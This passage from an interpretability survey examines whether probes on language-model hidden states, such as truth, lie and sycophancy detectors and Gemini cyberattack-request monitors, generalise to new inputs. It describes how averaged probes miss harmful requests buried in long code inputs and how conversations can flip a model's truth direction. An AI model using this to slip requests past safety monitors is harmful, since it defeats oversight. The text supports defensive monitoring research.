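This is consistent with the results on altered wording, where even refitted probes got worse. Typos and stray punctuation damage the text, while the questions from another task were well written. The two groups also probed for different things. A model's own answers may contain signs of its uncertainty that statements written by someone else lack.

Probes can still work under milder shifts. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies errors in matching entities to their obligations within a prompt. A frozen probe kept its advantage over the model's own confidence on all six models when the vocabulary, distracting text or amount of interference changed, with an average advantage of 0.100. When two of these changed together, the probe kept its advantage on five of the six.

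### Lost, moved or never found

A probe can transfer well without having found the right concept. In *Rift* (2026), probes for lying transferred between geography, science and history with a perfect AUROC of 1.000 for every pair. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template's surface structure. Such a probe would fail on a differently worded lie even if the hidden states still encoded that it was false.

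*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model has many truth directions, some general and some specific to one kind of statement. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on two other datasets. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked for dishonest statements, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because those statements broke the instruction.

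A single probe trained on all the datasets worked well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general direction exists and that the narrower probes had failed to find it. But on the dataset with the dishonest prompt, a successful probe has to rank false statements above true ones, so the general direction can't be tracking factual truth alone.

The other reason is that combining two separate directions can look like finding a shared one. In the earlier example, truth lies along the first coordinate in plain wording and the second in unfamiliar wording. A probe that adds the two coordinates and predicts "true" when the sum is above 3 is right every time in both, but that gives no particular reason to expect it to work on a third kind of wording. A better test is to leave one kind of statement out of training and then try the probe on it. In Ying and colleagues' results,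 probes trained on other kinds of truth did poorly on sycophantic answers, scoring 0.62 at best in the chat versions of Llama 70B and 8B. Probes on the same models reached 0.74 before the developers' final training for chat, which suggests that this training moved the models' representations of sycophantic answers away from those of other falsehoods.

Comparing probe directions can predict transfer, but only with a measure that takes the data into account. The ordinary cosine gives every coordinate equal weight. The version that Ying and colleagues use weights them by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

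cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Suppose hidden states have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. Weighting each coordinate by its variance raises the cosine to (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the probes disagree only on the second coordinate, which varies much less. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Computing the weighted cosine requires a probe trained on the new data, so it is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

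Several experiments on the same statements in both wordings could separate the three explanations:

- To test for loss, train new probes on the unfamiliar wording at every layer, including non-linear ones. If all of them fail, the information has probably gone, or at least is out of reach of such probes.
- To test for movement, use half of the statements to learn one linear map from the unfamiliar hidden states back to the familiar ones, without truth labels. Then apply the old probe to the other half. If it works again, the representations moved together and kept their structure.
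- To test whether the probe ever found truth, use familiar wording in which truth conflicts with its likely substitutes, such as the template or the answer that the prompt calls for. A truth probe should follow the truth.

Even a direction that passes all these tests may not affect the model's answers. Ying and colleagues checked this by shifting hidden states along their directions. Those specific to one kind of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but the general direction slightly lowered performance.

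### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Attention carries information from earlier text into the current hidden state, so an identically worded question can produce a different hidden state when the text before it changes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this can reverse a probe's classification.

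The researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions, supplied both answers in turn, and read the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". They trained a probe, a logistic regression, on these states to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. Their margin is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the other, summed over all questions. A question adds 3 to the margin if the factual answer scores 2 and the other scores −1, and subtracts 3 if those scores are swapped.

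A short exchange announcing "opposite day", with two examples of reversed answers, was enough to make the margin negative. The probe might have been tracking which answer was appropriate rather than which was factual. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that its direction had to work in both.

The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed one conversation about whether the model was conscious and another in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin turned negative for questions on the conversation's topic but stayed positive for general science questions. The model's answers changed similarly.

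| Questions | Accuracy with no earlier text | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts (either conversation) | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

A simple rotation of the whole space would have reversed the general questions too, and they did not reverse. The answers on one topic changed sides along a direction that otherwise kept its meaning. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the hidden states follow the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two models, the margin swung with each speaker, and stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect. This fits the view that the probe tracks what is true for the current role. Researchers could train a new probe on questions about the topic asked after the conversation to find out whether the real facts were still readable elsewhere.

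The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-weight one. The evidence covers only a few conversations. The greater practical worry is using these directions for steering. Before the chakras conversation, pushing the hidden state along one direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions on that topic, but afterwards the same push made it less likely to. The push had similar effects before and after the consciousness conversation.

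### Probes that miss a request in a long input

A probe can also fail because of how it combines scores from different tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then hid similar requests among large amounts of code.

| Probe | Attacks missed, short inputs | Attacks missed, long inputs |
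|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention-weighted average | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Attention-weighted, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% |

Averaging token scores across a long prompt dilutes the signal from a harmful request. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in the request scores 4 and every other token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 1.5, which is above a threshold of zero. In a 10,000-token prompt, the average falls to −0.975, even if the hidden states in the request are unchanged.

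The third probe in the table takes an attention-weighted average within a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so extra code cannot cancel a strong signal. But a longer input also has more harmless passages that might score highly by chance. This probe raised false alarms on 1.23% of long harmless inputs, while a probe that added up the highest single-token scores from 20 separate detectors raised them on 82.14%. Training on long inputs also worked, but Kramár and colleagues report that it cost 22 times as much.

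### Whether sparse-autoencoder features transfer better

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expresses a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary without labels, so its features might be less tied to one dataset than a probe's direction. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, using a dictionary of about 131,000 features. The task was to tell whether the model had enough information to answer a question.

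On the training questions, the best single features reached about 80% accuracy and linear probes about 90%, but neither transferred reliably to other questions. Some features matched the linear probe on a similar set of questions, and both methods did well on equations with missing variables. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions, and the linear probe did badly on questions about whether the model knew a celebrity. Combining several features raised accuracy on the original questions but not on the new ones.

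The dictionary contained good features for some of the new datasets, but they were not the ones that scored best on the training questions. Heindrich and colleagues could identify them only by using labels from the new datasets, so these features are little help to a user without such labels.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a reason why both methods can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. A model may represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Suppose concepts A, B and C have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, −0.6). A probe for A is trained on two examples, A with B at (1, 1) and B with C at (−0.8, 0.4). It uses the difference between them, (1.8, 0.6), as its direction and places its boundary at their midpoint, (0.1, 0.7). A with C is at (0.2, −0.6), which is (0.1, −1.3) relative to the midpoint. Its score is 1.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 ×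 (−1.3) = −0.6, so the probe misses A. Sparse coding searches for the fewest concepts whose directions add up to the hidden state. Given the three directions, it finds A and C. In the paper's tests, sparse coding recovered concepts that sparse autoencoders did not, although it needs a good dictionary of directions and a new search for every input.

Sparse autoencoders may still help to flag unfamiliar inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that such inputs needed more features and often had larger reconstruction errors. The need for more features is compatible with hidden states on hard problems being concentrated in fewer coordinates, because a feature can point in any direction, not just along a coordinate.

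### Training choices that help a probe transfer

Stacey and colleagues found that the choices that most affect transfer make little difference on familiar data. Their scores are averages for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B over three datasets.

| Hidden states the probe uses | Same dataset | Different task |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer's tokens | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Last layer, average over the answer's tokens | 0.52 | −0.05 |
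| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.09 |

A developer who tested only on the same dataset would see almost no reason to prefer the first option to the third. The number of layers in the probe mattered much less. Linear probes trained by gradient descent transferred about as well as the small network (0.26 on a different task), but those fitted by an exact formula scored 0.05.

The choice of correctness label matters most for long answers. The researchers usually scored correctness with AlignScore, a model that checks an answer's consistency with a reference. Training on a language model's judgements instead slightly improved transfer on short answers. On long answers, a probe trained on those judgements scored −0.08 against AlignScore even on its own dataset, compared with 0.39 for a probe trained on AlignScore. Transfer on long answers was better when the researchers used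 language-model judgements for both training and testing. The two labels evidently measure different kinds of correctness, so a probe trained to detect one may not detect the other.

Varied training data helps when it includes the kind of change the probe will be tested on. In the first comparison, a probe trained on many datasets scored 0.46, while one trained on a single dataset for the same task scored 0.26. But when Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to their probe's training data, the probe still failed on a conversation about chakras.

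When no suitable training data exists, a system can rely less on the probe as inputs become less familiar. Stacey and colleagues built a system that measures how far a hidden state is from the training data and relies more on the model's own answer probability as that distance grows. For short answers from Llama, it scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.57 on a different task, where the answer probability alone also scored 0.57. It did not solve the problem for long answers, where neither the probe nor the answer probability was reliable.
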